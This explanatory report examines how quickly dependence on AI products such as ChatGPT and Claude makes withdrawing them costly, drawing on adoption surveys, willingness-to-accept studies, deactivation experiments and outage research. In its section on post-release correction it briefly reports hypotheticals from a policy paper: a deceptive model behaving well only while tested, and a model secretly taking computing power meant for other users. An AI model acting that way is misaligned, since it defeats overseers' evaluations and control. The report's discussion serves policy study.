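# How fast dependence on AI products makes withdrawing them costly

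## What withdrawing an AI product means and why the cost grows

Most AI models that people use every day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that the developer owns or rents. People use a model through an app or a website, and other software uses it through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. Since every request passes through systems the developer controls, the developer can stop serving the model at any time, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to stop.

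Suppose a model with millions of users turns out to have a dangerous flaw, such as a way of wording requests that gets past its safeguards and produces usable instructions for making a pathogen. Whoever decides whether to switch the model off has to weigh the danger against what the users would lose. In the week of release, they would lose very little. Two years later, the flaw would be just as dangerous, but users would lose far more, because some may have built products around the model and others may no longer employ the people who used to do its work.

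### Kinds of withdrawal

Withdrawal means ending or suspending access to an AI model or product that people already use, whoever orders it. The EU AI Act defines the word more narrowly. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means taking back or disabling a system that organisations already have. Recall is closer to the problem here, and it is the costlier measure because it can take a system away from people who use it.

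A suspension is a withdrawal meant to be temporary. Anthropic suspended its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all users on 12 June 2026 because of a US export-control order, and restored them 19 days later, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users seldom know at first how long a suspension will last. Those who cannot wait have to pay to switch to another model even if the first one returns, so a suspension can cost them nearly as much as a permanent loss.

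Retirement is a provider's planned, permanent withdrawal of a model, usually with notice and a named successor. Developers call the announcement a deprecation. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it retires models because of the cost and complexity of keeping old ones available. Retirements are routine, and Anthropic announced at least six in 2026. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and it sometimes gives exactly that. On 23 November 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027 and that they should move to Claude Opus 5.5. After the retirement date, an application that still calls the old model gets an error. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three for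 specialised variants, but it may retire preview versions with as little as two weeks' notice.

The disruption also depends on how much is withdrawn at once. Users who lose one model can often switch to another from the same company. On the day of the June order, Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would stay available. Losing an entire provider, as the Pentagon did when it removed Claude in 2026, is more disruptive because the customer needs a new supplier and new contracts. Withdrawing a capability, such as AI's ability to write software, would be the largest loss, and a government would have to act against every provider to do it. It would also have to deal with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and which their developers cannot shut off.

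### Adoption and dependence

Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use a product at all. Dependence is how much worse off users would be, and for how long, if someone took the product away.

Two delivery drivers might both follow the navigation app on their phones every working day. One has driven around the same town for twenty years and the other moved there last month. If the app stops working, the first loses a few minutes here and there. The second misses half the day's deliveries and struggles for weeks, until the streets become familiar. A survey of adoption would count the two drivers as the same. It would also miss a change in either driver's dependence. If the experienced driver let the app pick every route for five years while the town rebuilt its road system, that driver would become more dependent with no change in adoption.

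The number of people who use an AI product is an upper limit on how many its withdrawal could hurt directly, but it doesn't measure how badly they would be hurt.

### What a withdrawal costs

Users lose value from the moment access ends until they have a working substitute, which may be another model, an older software tool or a person doing the job by hand. Because this loss builds up daily, the length of the gap matters as much as the usefulness of the product. Withdrawing a very useful model may cause less loss if users can easily switch to a good rival than withdrawing a mediocre one built into a hospital's records system.

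Migration is the work of moving an application or organisation to a different model. Even a planned move takes some care. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. The switching cost is the money, time and risk of the move, and a customer incurs it once per move.

Some organisations will have no staff ready to take over when they withdraw an AI product. A firm that replaced the team that answered customers' letters with a model will have to recruit and train a new one, and a team that stayed but is out of practice will have to relearn the work. Deskilling is the loss of a person's or organisation's ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes it over. The expense of reversing it is easy to overlook because nothing reveals the loss while the machine is running.

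The economic cost of a withdrawal is roughly the value lost each day multiplied by the days without a substitute, plus the one-time expenses of migration and rebuilding. Withdrawal also meets political resistance, as users protest, companies lobby for exemptions and agencies argue that their own work is too important to interrupt. They put pressure on whoever has to order the withdrawal, which can block it even when it would be well worth the economic cost.

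A notice period, the time between the announcement and the loss of access, reduces some of these costs much more than others. It can nearly eliminate the gap in service, because customers can have the substitute running before the old model stops. Engineers still have to do most of the migration work, but they can do it in normal working hours, with time for tests. Notice periods of the length now usual probably do little to replace lost staff and skills, since 60 days is hardly enough to hire and train a department. Notice could either reduce or increase political resistance, because people who have time to adjust have less to complain about but also have time to organise.

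A dangerous flaw, however, may leave no time for notice. Each day of warning gives someone another day to exploit the flaw, and the announcement itself may draw attention to it. OpenAI's minimum notice periods have an exception for cases where safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. In those cases, the August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page promised customers only "as much notice as reasonably possible". A long run of orderly retirements is therefore weak evidence about what an emergency withdrawal would cost.

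### Correcting mistakes after release

AI developers test a model, release it, watch what happens and fix what goes wrong. Safety researchers care about withdrawal because this method relies on the developer being able to undo a release. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out what that ability would require. Much of its scheme comes from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins.

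O'Brien and colleagues start from the premise that tests before release will miss things, because the methods are immature and the range of possible uses is enormous. Some failures appear only when a model meets other software or users with hostile intent. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Harms can also take time to develop. A model can also become more capable after release, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways of prompting it. They point out that such discoveries may come long after release, when many other systems may already contain the model. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up that draws on their report, counts new integrations among the sources of new risk. Integration also makes software depend on a model, so the same step can create a danger and make the model harder to remove.

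The proposal is that developers prepare a range of "deployment corrections" in advance:

- blocking particular users, or admitting only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
- filtering its outputs or removing features;
- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes applications;
- shutting the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

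Dependence is one reason for having so many steps short of shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues expect that users will come to rely on new models, and that the problem will worsen as more people adopt them and put them to more sensitive uses. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then press the developer to leave the model as it is. They contrast this with two early shutdowns. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much other software to depend on it. These two easy cases can't show how quickly withdrawal becomes harder after the third day, and the paper doesn't measure this. O'Brien and colleagues list the concrete consequences of pulling a model as a question for future research.

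Its practical advice is mostly about making shutdown bearable. Developers should write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, and should make exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service, so that they are not under contractual pressure to restore a dangerous model. Customers in safety-critical fields should have a fallback ready: an earlier model, conventional software or human operators. Partners that hold a copy of the model should have to follow the developer's decision. This last requirement matters because developers do not always control all access to their models. According to Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, sets its own retirement dates.

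The fallbacks look less secure in the paper's own hypothetical scenarios. In one, a model has been on sale for six months when attackers learn to defeat its filters. The company considers keeping it available to approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hijack their accounts and cuts everyone off. Emergency meetings follow about whether rival models must be withdrawn too. In another, a model has been secretly taking over computing power meant for other users, and its developer refuses to restore any earlier version until it has checked them for the same tendency. A flaw shared by related models would thus make the closest substitutes unavailable when customers need them. Human operators are a fallback only where they are still employed and still know the job. O'Brien and colleagues also concede that firms building on a model may neglect their backups, even if their contracts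 require them.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to withdraw a model. They lose revenue and reputation, and their customers may move to a less cautious competitor and stay there. The authors suggest that a mutual insurance pool, like those shipowners use, could cover part of the loss. None of the scheme applies to open-weight models, for which they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable.

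### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing what they are and having the power to change the technology. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it. By the time the harms are visible, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

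Collingridge's example was the car, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they couldn't have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time anyone could see these effects, other technologies had grown up around the car and would have had to change with it. Collingridge called this entrenchment. An AI model can become entrenched in much the same way, as engineers tune applications to its outputs and office workers build routines that rely on it.

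Waiting for better information does not solve the problem, because that information comes from people using the product. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the tension arises because a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Millions of users will find a flaw in an AI model sooner than a small test group would, but they are also the people a withdrawal would hurt.

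Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices he called corrigible, meaning that a mistake would come to light quickly, do little damage and cost little to reverse. He called the expense of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". According to Genus and Stirling, he favoured options with low fixed costs when nobody could know the control cost in advance, and he wanted several technical options kept open so that society would not rely on one. A company following this advice today would keep a second model tested and ready, and some staff able to do the work without either model. Collingridge accepted that such flexibility is usually expensive. Competition also discourages it, since rivals tend to concentrate on perfecting the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

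Croy objects that the advice undermines itself. Deciding how much to spend on corrigibility requires some idea of how likely and severe the mistakes will be, and Collingridge denied that anyone could have this early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee polluted air, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. Croy thinks prediction improves gradually. The consequences of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. Croy also thinks it is enough to keep some corrigible options among those under development.

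The objection seems right, and AI models in late 2026 are in some ways closer to the electric car. Developers cannot predict the next dangerous flaw, but they have switched off dozens of models and can see from their own records who still uses an old one. They can therefore estimate part of the control cost beforehand. Frequent replacement also limits how entrenched any single version can become. The August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, after sixteen months. But its users are supposed to move to a newer model, so their dependence on having some model of this kind carries over.

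## How fast people and firms have taken up AI since 2022

### ChatGPT's user counts

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The company usually reports ChatGPT's size in weekly active users, meaning people who sent at least one message in the past seven days, but it publishes the number irregularly. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison recorded one count that a spokesperson confirmed to The Verge (Willison, 2024) and quoted another from Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (Willison, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 800 million users at a developer conference, according to WERSM's *ChatGPT hits 800 million weekly active users*. OpenAI gave the next figure in a blog post, which eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) covers. The Information, a technology news site, based the July 2026 count on numbers that OpenAI had shared internally,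 and TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) repeated it. The newest count is in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Date | Weekly users | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | OpenAI, in Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | OpenAI, in Willison |
| February 2025 | 400 million | TNW |
| March 2025 | 500 million | Nick Turley, in Willison |
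| August 2025 | 700 million | Nick Turley, in Willison |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Sam Altman, in WERSM |
| February 2026 | 900 million | OpenAI, in eWEEK |
| July 2026 | almost 1 billion | The Information, in TNW |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

ChatGPT's weekly user count doubled three times between November 2023 and October 2025, with each doubling taking nine months or less. Growth then slowed, and OpenAI reached a billion weekly users about seven months later than the end-of-2025 date it had hoped for. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, which also draws on reporting by The Information, links the slowdown to a backlash against the GPT-5 model and to stronger competition. The jump to 1.2 billion two months later looks unusually large compared with growth in the preceding months. OpenAI described the total as "our collective 1.2B weekly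 users", so it may include users of its other products, although Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported it as ChatGPT's alone.

Monthly user counts are higher than weekly counts for the same product because they include anyone who used it even once in the month. PYMNTS dates ChatGPT's first billion monthly app users to May 2026, and TNW dates it to June. Google's rival, Gemini, had 950 million monthly users that summer, which can't be compared with ChatGPT's weekly count. On 31 July, OpenAI announced more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The same article puts Facebook's time to reach a billion at six years. Counted from launch day, Facebook took about eight and a half years and ChatGPT under four, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

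### Surveys of individuals

User counts leave out people who use only rival products, and they measure the number of accounts more reliably than the number of people. Representative surveys avoid both problems. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have asked US adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter since August 2024 whether they use generative AI, for their job or outside it. They report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that the share who do was 45% in August 2024, 56% in November 2025 and 62% in May 2026. The rise in the latest quarter, almost four percentage points, was as large as any earlier quarterly rise. These shares can include occasional users, such as people who ask a chatbot for a recipe now and then.

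The same economists compared AI with two earlier technologies. They first estimated that nearly 40% of adults were using AI in August 2024, and later revised that figure upwards. Even the first estimate was well above the 20% that the internet had reached after two years and the personal computer after three, according to Deming's interview with the Harvard Gazette (2024). The published study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), measures adoption from each technology's first mass-market product. On that basis, AI has spread faster than both earlier technologies overall, and faster than the personal computer at work.

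The ranking seems sound, but people needed very different things to start using each of the three technologies. A household in the early 1980s had to buy a computer. In the mid-1990s, getting online took a computer, a modem and a subscription. In 2022 most people could open ChatGPT in a browser they already had, so much of the speed of AI adoption comes from people already having computers and internet access. Someone who had just spent a month's wages on a computer also had a strong reason to keep using it, which someone with a free account doesn't have.

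*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in AI adoption between the US and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the workforce and the kinds of firms explain an important share of these gaps. Adoption also tends to be higher where firms actively encourage it.

### Surveys of firms

Two surveys taken about a month apart at the end of 2025 measured AI adoption among American firms in different ways. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms use AI, while the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted it.

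The Census Bureau's figure and the executives' figure can both be right, as Allen (2026) explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The Census Bureau counts every firm once, so a bakery with four employees counts as much as a bank with 200,000. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more make up under 1% of the total but employ 56% of workers, and they have adopted AI the most. The Census figure is closer to the number of businesses that would have to find a substitute if AI products were withdrawn. Allen treats the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work.

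Reported AI use also depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", then widened the question to any business function. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 159% with the change, so figures from before and after it are not directly comparable. On the wider question, the share of firms using AI had grown from 18% to about a quarter by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

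Surveys of business leaders that do not aim to represent all firms produce much higher figures. Almost nine in ten respondents to the consultancy McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisations regularly use AI in at least one function, according to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the survey drew 1,719 online responses from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so it is better evidence about large companies than about businesses in general.

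### Frequency, hours and tasks

The simplest way to separate occasional users from heavy ones is by how often they use AI. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that the shares a year earlier were 45%, 23% and 10%. Daily users therefore grew from 22% to 30% of everyone who uses AI at work.

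Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how many days they used AI last week and for how long on those days, because frequency of use doesn't show how long each session lasts. People answer in broad bands, so "one to four hours" on each of five workdays could mean anything from five to twenty hours a week. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, they take the midpoint between the lowest and highest totals the answers allow. They also ask how much time AI saved.

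*Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports that the share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

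About three-quarters of the growth in AI-assisted working hours came from more people using AI, and a quarter from heavier use. Assisted hours grew by about half, while the number of weekly users grew by 39%. If users work average hours, AI assisted roughly 14.5% of the average weekly user's working time at the start and 16% at the end, which is a little over six hours of a 40-hour week. The time saved per user hardly changed, at a little over two hours a week.

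Existing users could be using AI more over time without these averages showing it, because newcomers who start with light use pull the averages down. The survey also measures only time spent actively using AI, so it might not count the hours an agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task by itself, spends working.

For Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But among the workers who perform a given task, the share who use AI for it exceeds half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it doesn't exceed 70% for any task.

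For almost every task, most people who do it still do it without AI, so if AI were withdrawn, there would be colleagues who know the older method and perhaps never gave it up. The few exceptions include reading documents for technical information and preparing research reports, where about 61% of the people who do the task use AI for it. Colleagues who work without AI may also be harder to find in computing and some professional occupations. About 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI somewhere in their job, as do roughly 80% of programmers, public relations specialists and personal financial advisers.

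### Whether use deepens over time

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a 0.1% sample of people who opened individual accounts between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026. An automated classifier sorted their messages into 53 categories of task. After six months, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they joined and had tried twice as many categories.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is a running total. It can only go up, and a category still counts if someone tried it once in November and never again. The study also leaves out people who sent nothing in the 28 days after signing up, who presumably had the least use for the product. Since the data stop at the end of May 2026, only people who joined in the first six or seven weeks can have reached the six-month mark. The rise in messages is better evidence, because the number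 of messages could have fallen.

Bick and his co-authors find that workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, even among people who do similar work. They think this is probably because learning to use AI for one purpose makes it easier to use for the next. But people who see more uses for AI from the start may also adopt it earlier, so the comparison can't fully show that experience causes the difference.

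OpenAI measures companies' use of its products by counting output tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces, per active user. In June 2026 the top tenth of its business customers generated 8.3 times as many per user as typical firms, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). The ratio was only 2.6 in January, Capelouto (2026) reports in *The gap is widening between corporate AI adopters and laggards*. Unlike hours of active use, tokens capture work that agents do unattended. But they measure volume, and an agent that fails at the same job all night also produces many tokens. Still, a gap that triples in five months suggests that a small group of firms is moving away from the rest, and a withdrawal would probably hit that group far harder than the average suggests.

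### From adoption to dependence

People have adopted AI quickly, but the user counts give little evidence that it is already too entrenched to withdraw. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, signed no contract and installed no equipment. In February 2026, ChatGPT had just over 50 million subscribers among 900 million weekly users, or a little over 5%. By September, Sina reported, about 35 million people a week were using ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for workplace tasks and coding, which is roughly 3% of the weekly total.

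People may be able to leave an AI product as quickly as they started using it. Muppidi reports in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of app downloads rose after Google released a new version in late 2025. A download shows only that someone tried Gemini, and many people presumably kept ChatGPT too. Having both would make losing either one much easier to bear, but it wouldn't help people who lost every chatbot at once. Users might also want a lot in exchange for giving up a product, even if it is free.

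User counts are an especially misleading measure of dependence when a new model is added to an existing product. When OpenAI put GPT-5 into ChatGPT in August 2025, about 700 million people were already using ChatGPT each week. The model therefore had a very large number of users almost immediately, before more than a few of them could have come to rely on anything specific to it.

Companies also report less change than the adoption figures would suggest. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37% of respondents said AI had affected their operating profit. The previous year's figure was 39%, and most of those respondents put the effect at under 5% of profit, according to PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia.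 Just under 70% of their firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity.

Low profits are weaker evidence of low dependence than they seem. Suppose every accountancy firm in a city starts drafting tax returns with AI, and competition forces them to cut their fees, so none of them earns more than before. A firm that then lost its AI would have to do as much work as it did before AI, but for the lower fee, and might go out of business before the tax season ended.

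How firms have organised their work is probably a better guide. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told a US Senate committee how slowly electricity replaced steam in factories. The change began in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the transition lasted until the 1940s (Rinehart 2026, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*). Steam-powered factories had a central engine that drove the machines through belts, and the biggest gains from electricity came after owners redesigned their factories to suit it.

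Rinehart's point is about productivity, but the history is also relevant to withdrawing AI products. An owner who had only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the belts could have gone back to steam fairly easily, but one who had redesigned the factory would have had to rebuild it.

Most firms seem to be nearer the first stage with AI. The benefits at work appear mainly in individual tasks rather than broader workplace systems, according to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*. In McKinsey's survey, only 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents in IT, the function where this was most common. But the share of organisations using AI that are extending it across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44% in a year, so the redesign has begun in some places. Software can be reorganised much faster than a factory floor, so AI may take far less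 than fifty years to reach the second stage.

Dependence would probably keep growing for a while even if adoption stopped. If OpenAI's latest count of weekly ChatGPT users is comparable with the 800 million of October 2025, at least a third of them were not using it weekly a year earlier. Many are still in their first months of use, when people have found only a few uses for it.

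## What users lose when access stops

Most people pay nothing for AI products, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they would miss the products. Economists can instead measure willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment someone would take to give up a product for a set time. This fits withdrawal better than asking what people would pay to get the product, because a withdrawal takes away something they already have. People usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

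### The price of a month without AI

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,491 American users of generative AI in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. It asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for one month in exchange for one sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

One yes or no doesn't reveal a person's minimum, but the share of people who accept rises with the offer, and the researchers work out the spread of minimums from that. They use a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices, in which the probability that someone accepts p dollars is:

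Pr(accept p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

The survey answers determine α and β. The slope, β, measures how strongly people respond to larger offers. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, going from $10 to $20 has the same effect on the odds of acceptance as going from $100 to $200.

The median is the offer that half of users would accept. At that point α + β ln p is zero, so the median is e^(−α/β).

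The mean takes another step. Someone whose minimum is $30 would refuse every offer below $30. Adding up the share of users who would refuse, dollar by dollar, therefore gives the average minimum:

Mean = ∫ (1 − Pr(accept p)) dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

The researchers stop at $500, their highest offer, so a person who would want $5,000 counts as wanting $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
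| Mean, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total value, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

These figures come from the paper's results table, but the text twice gives the 2025 median as $2.27. The survey included no offers between $1 and $10, so it could not have measured the median very precisely.

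The median more than tripled between the two surveys, while the mean rose by 27%. An earlier, smaller survey in December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, had put the median at $0.52, which suggests that half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for that amount or less. The typical user's loss was still modest in March 2026, but it had grown quickly.

The total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months. For comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for worldwide consumer revenue from these tools in 2025. A regulator who counted only the developer's lost sales would miss most of the cost of a withdrawal.

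### Who would lose most

The published median and mean are enough to recover the whole curve for March 2026. The share of users who would refuse an offer of p dollars simplifies to 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β), where m is the median and β is the slope. The median is $11.48, and a slope of about 0.41 gives the published mean of $124.50. That slope implies that the chance of acceptance rises by about 8.5 percentage points for each unit of ln p, close to the 8.7 points in the paper's regressions.

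| Offer for one month | Share of users who would refuse, on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 17% |

A slope this low means that users value access very differently. More than a quarter would give up AI for a dollar, and about one in six would turn down $500. The half of users who would accept the least account for only about 1% of the total loss, while the 29% who would refuse $100 account for more than 90% of it. If a government withdrew every chatbot, most users would probably complain but adapt, and a minority would fight hard against it. That minority would number more than 30 million people in the US.

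The survey is weakest on these people. Because the slope is below 1, the area under the curve grows without limit, so the model has a finite mean only if someone chooses a cap. Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 would raise the mean to about $200. But the curve also seems too high at the top, since only 12% of respondents refused $500. The median is much less sensitive to either problem.

How often people use AI is the best predictor of how much money they would want in exchange for giving it up. With other characteristics held constant, the median amount is about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. Using AI for work adds about $9 and having a paid subscription adds only about $3, so subscription status would be a poor guide to who would lose the most.

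The amount people want to be paid to give up AI tools does not depend significantly on whether they use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, or on how many such tools they use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be because the average user can easily replace one with another. Their offer covered all the tools at once, so someone who lost only ChatGPT would presumably want far less.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, based on a third survey in July 2026, estimates the total at $183 billion a year, 58% more than in July 2025. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth since then came from new users. If the Lab used the 62% adoption rate that Bick and his co-authors found for May, the mean value per user was about $119 a month. It may have fallen because newcomers use AI less, or the change may be noise. Either way, it would be a mistake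 to assume that the previous winter's steep rise will continue.

### What the survey leaves out

Nobody in these surveys lost access or received any money, and people may answer differently when the offer is real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this bias would probably affect every survey wave, so the trend is more reliable than the levels.

The one-month limit matters more for withdrawal, because a person can put off some jobs or borrow a colleague's notes for a month, but not for a year. The researchers accept that the payment needed for a year may be more than twelve times the monthly one.

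The survey also covers only consumers. Nearly half of the March respondents used AI for their job, but they answered for themselves, and the payment an employee would accept to go without AI for a month may be a poor measure of what the employer would lose. The survey doesn't include firms that have built AI into their own products.

Giving up AI alone also differs from losing it along with everyone else. A copywriter who accepts the offer has to compete for a month against copywriters who still have chatbots, so part of the sum people ask for is probably compensation for falling behind. If a government switched off every chatbot, the copywriter's rivals would slow down too, but the copywriter could no longer ask a friend to run a draft through ChatGPT.

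### Paying people to stop

Researchers have also paid people to actually go without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They assigned 306 to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses for AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from other devices.

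Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the study, 214 (81%) never broke the rule. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues the questions they would have asked a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

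The two groups also spent about the same time working. This is only mildly reassuring, because people can work their usual hours and get less done, and the study did not measure output. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a trial that could help fill this gap, since it gives participants thinking tasks in the laboratory as their access to chatbots changes.

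A bigger problem is that Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to stop for a payment of $40 a week, or about $170 a month. On the curve for March 2026, roughly a quarter of all AI users would have refused that rate, and the proportion is probably higher among daily users. The experiment shows that many regular users can cope without AI for two weeks, but it left out the users who would lose the most.

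*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, looked at how heavier users worked without language models. Ten people in South Korea, six of them students, kept diaries while they went without the models for four working days. Tasks took longer than they expected, and one participant worked overtime. Some accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. They had got out of the habit of searching the web with keywords and were reluctant to bother other people with questions, though two who did ask found the answers more helpful than a chatbot's. Several also felt the work was more their own.

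Participants dealt with part of the loss by waiting. One put tasks off until the study was over. Another said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Ten diaries are too few to show how common this is, but they suggest why a short break with a known end date is less disruptive than an open-ended one. People can choose a convenient week and save the hardest jobs for later.

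### What happens during outages

Technical failures interrupt everyone who is using the service without warning, including people who would never volunteer for an experiment. ChatGPT failed repeatedly in July 2023, less than eight months after its launch, and Confino (2023) reports in *‘ChatGPT is down’ is the new ‘dog ate my homework’* that the outages left students and professionals scrambling.

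The best measurements come from the stock market, where researchers can see activity minute by minute. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that trading volume in US shares fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. They studied eight major outages between February and August 2023, which lasted from 18 minutes to about four hours. The size of the fall is less certain. Two articles from Singapore Management University, where the researchers worked, give different figures, roughly 10% of average volume in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6% in the other.

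According to Chong, trading volume began to fall markedly only about half an hour into a ChatGPT outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information and not to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies that had just published news. It was also stronger among professional investors than among amateurs, so it was not limited to people with few other resources.

Eight outages is a small sample, but Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) supports the result with 21 outages from 2023 and 2024. Amateur investors' trading volume was 5.6% lower during those outages than at the same times of day on the five previous trading days, and they made 6.3% fewer trades. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT's release, amateurs' trades began to follow the signals that an AI model draws from the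 news, and that this pattern faded whenever ChatGPT was down.

Some investors had therefore built ChatGPT into their work within nine months of its release. It is less clear whether they lost anything during outages, since they may have made the same trades later. The effect on everyone else is also disputed. Cheng and his co-authors conclude that trading with AI makes share prices more informative in the long run. In Xiaoxue He's data, prices were about 9% less volatile during outages and trading became cheaper, apparently because amateurs stopped making the same trades at the same time. The value users place on a product can thus exceed what society would lose without it.

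Few studies have examined how outages affect other kinds of work. For programming, the closest evidence comes from a longer interruption, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that novice developers' output fell by 15.2% during the ban, while more experienced developers' output did not change significantly.

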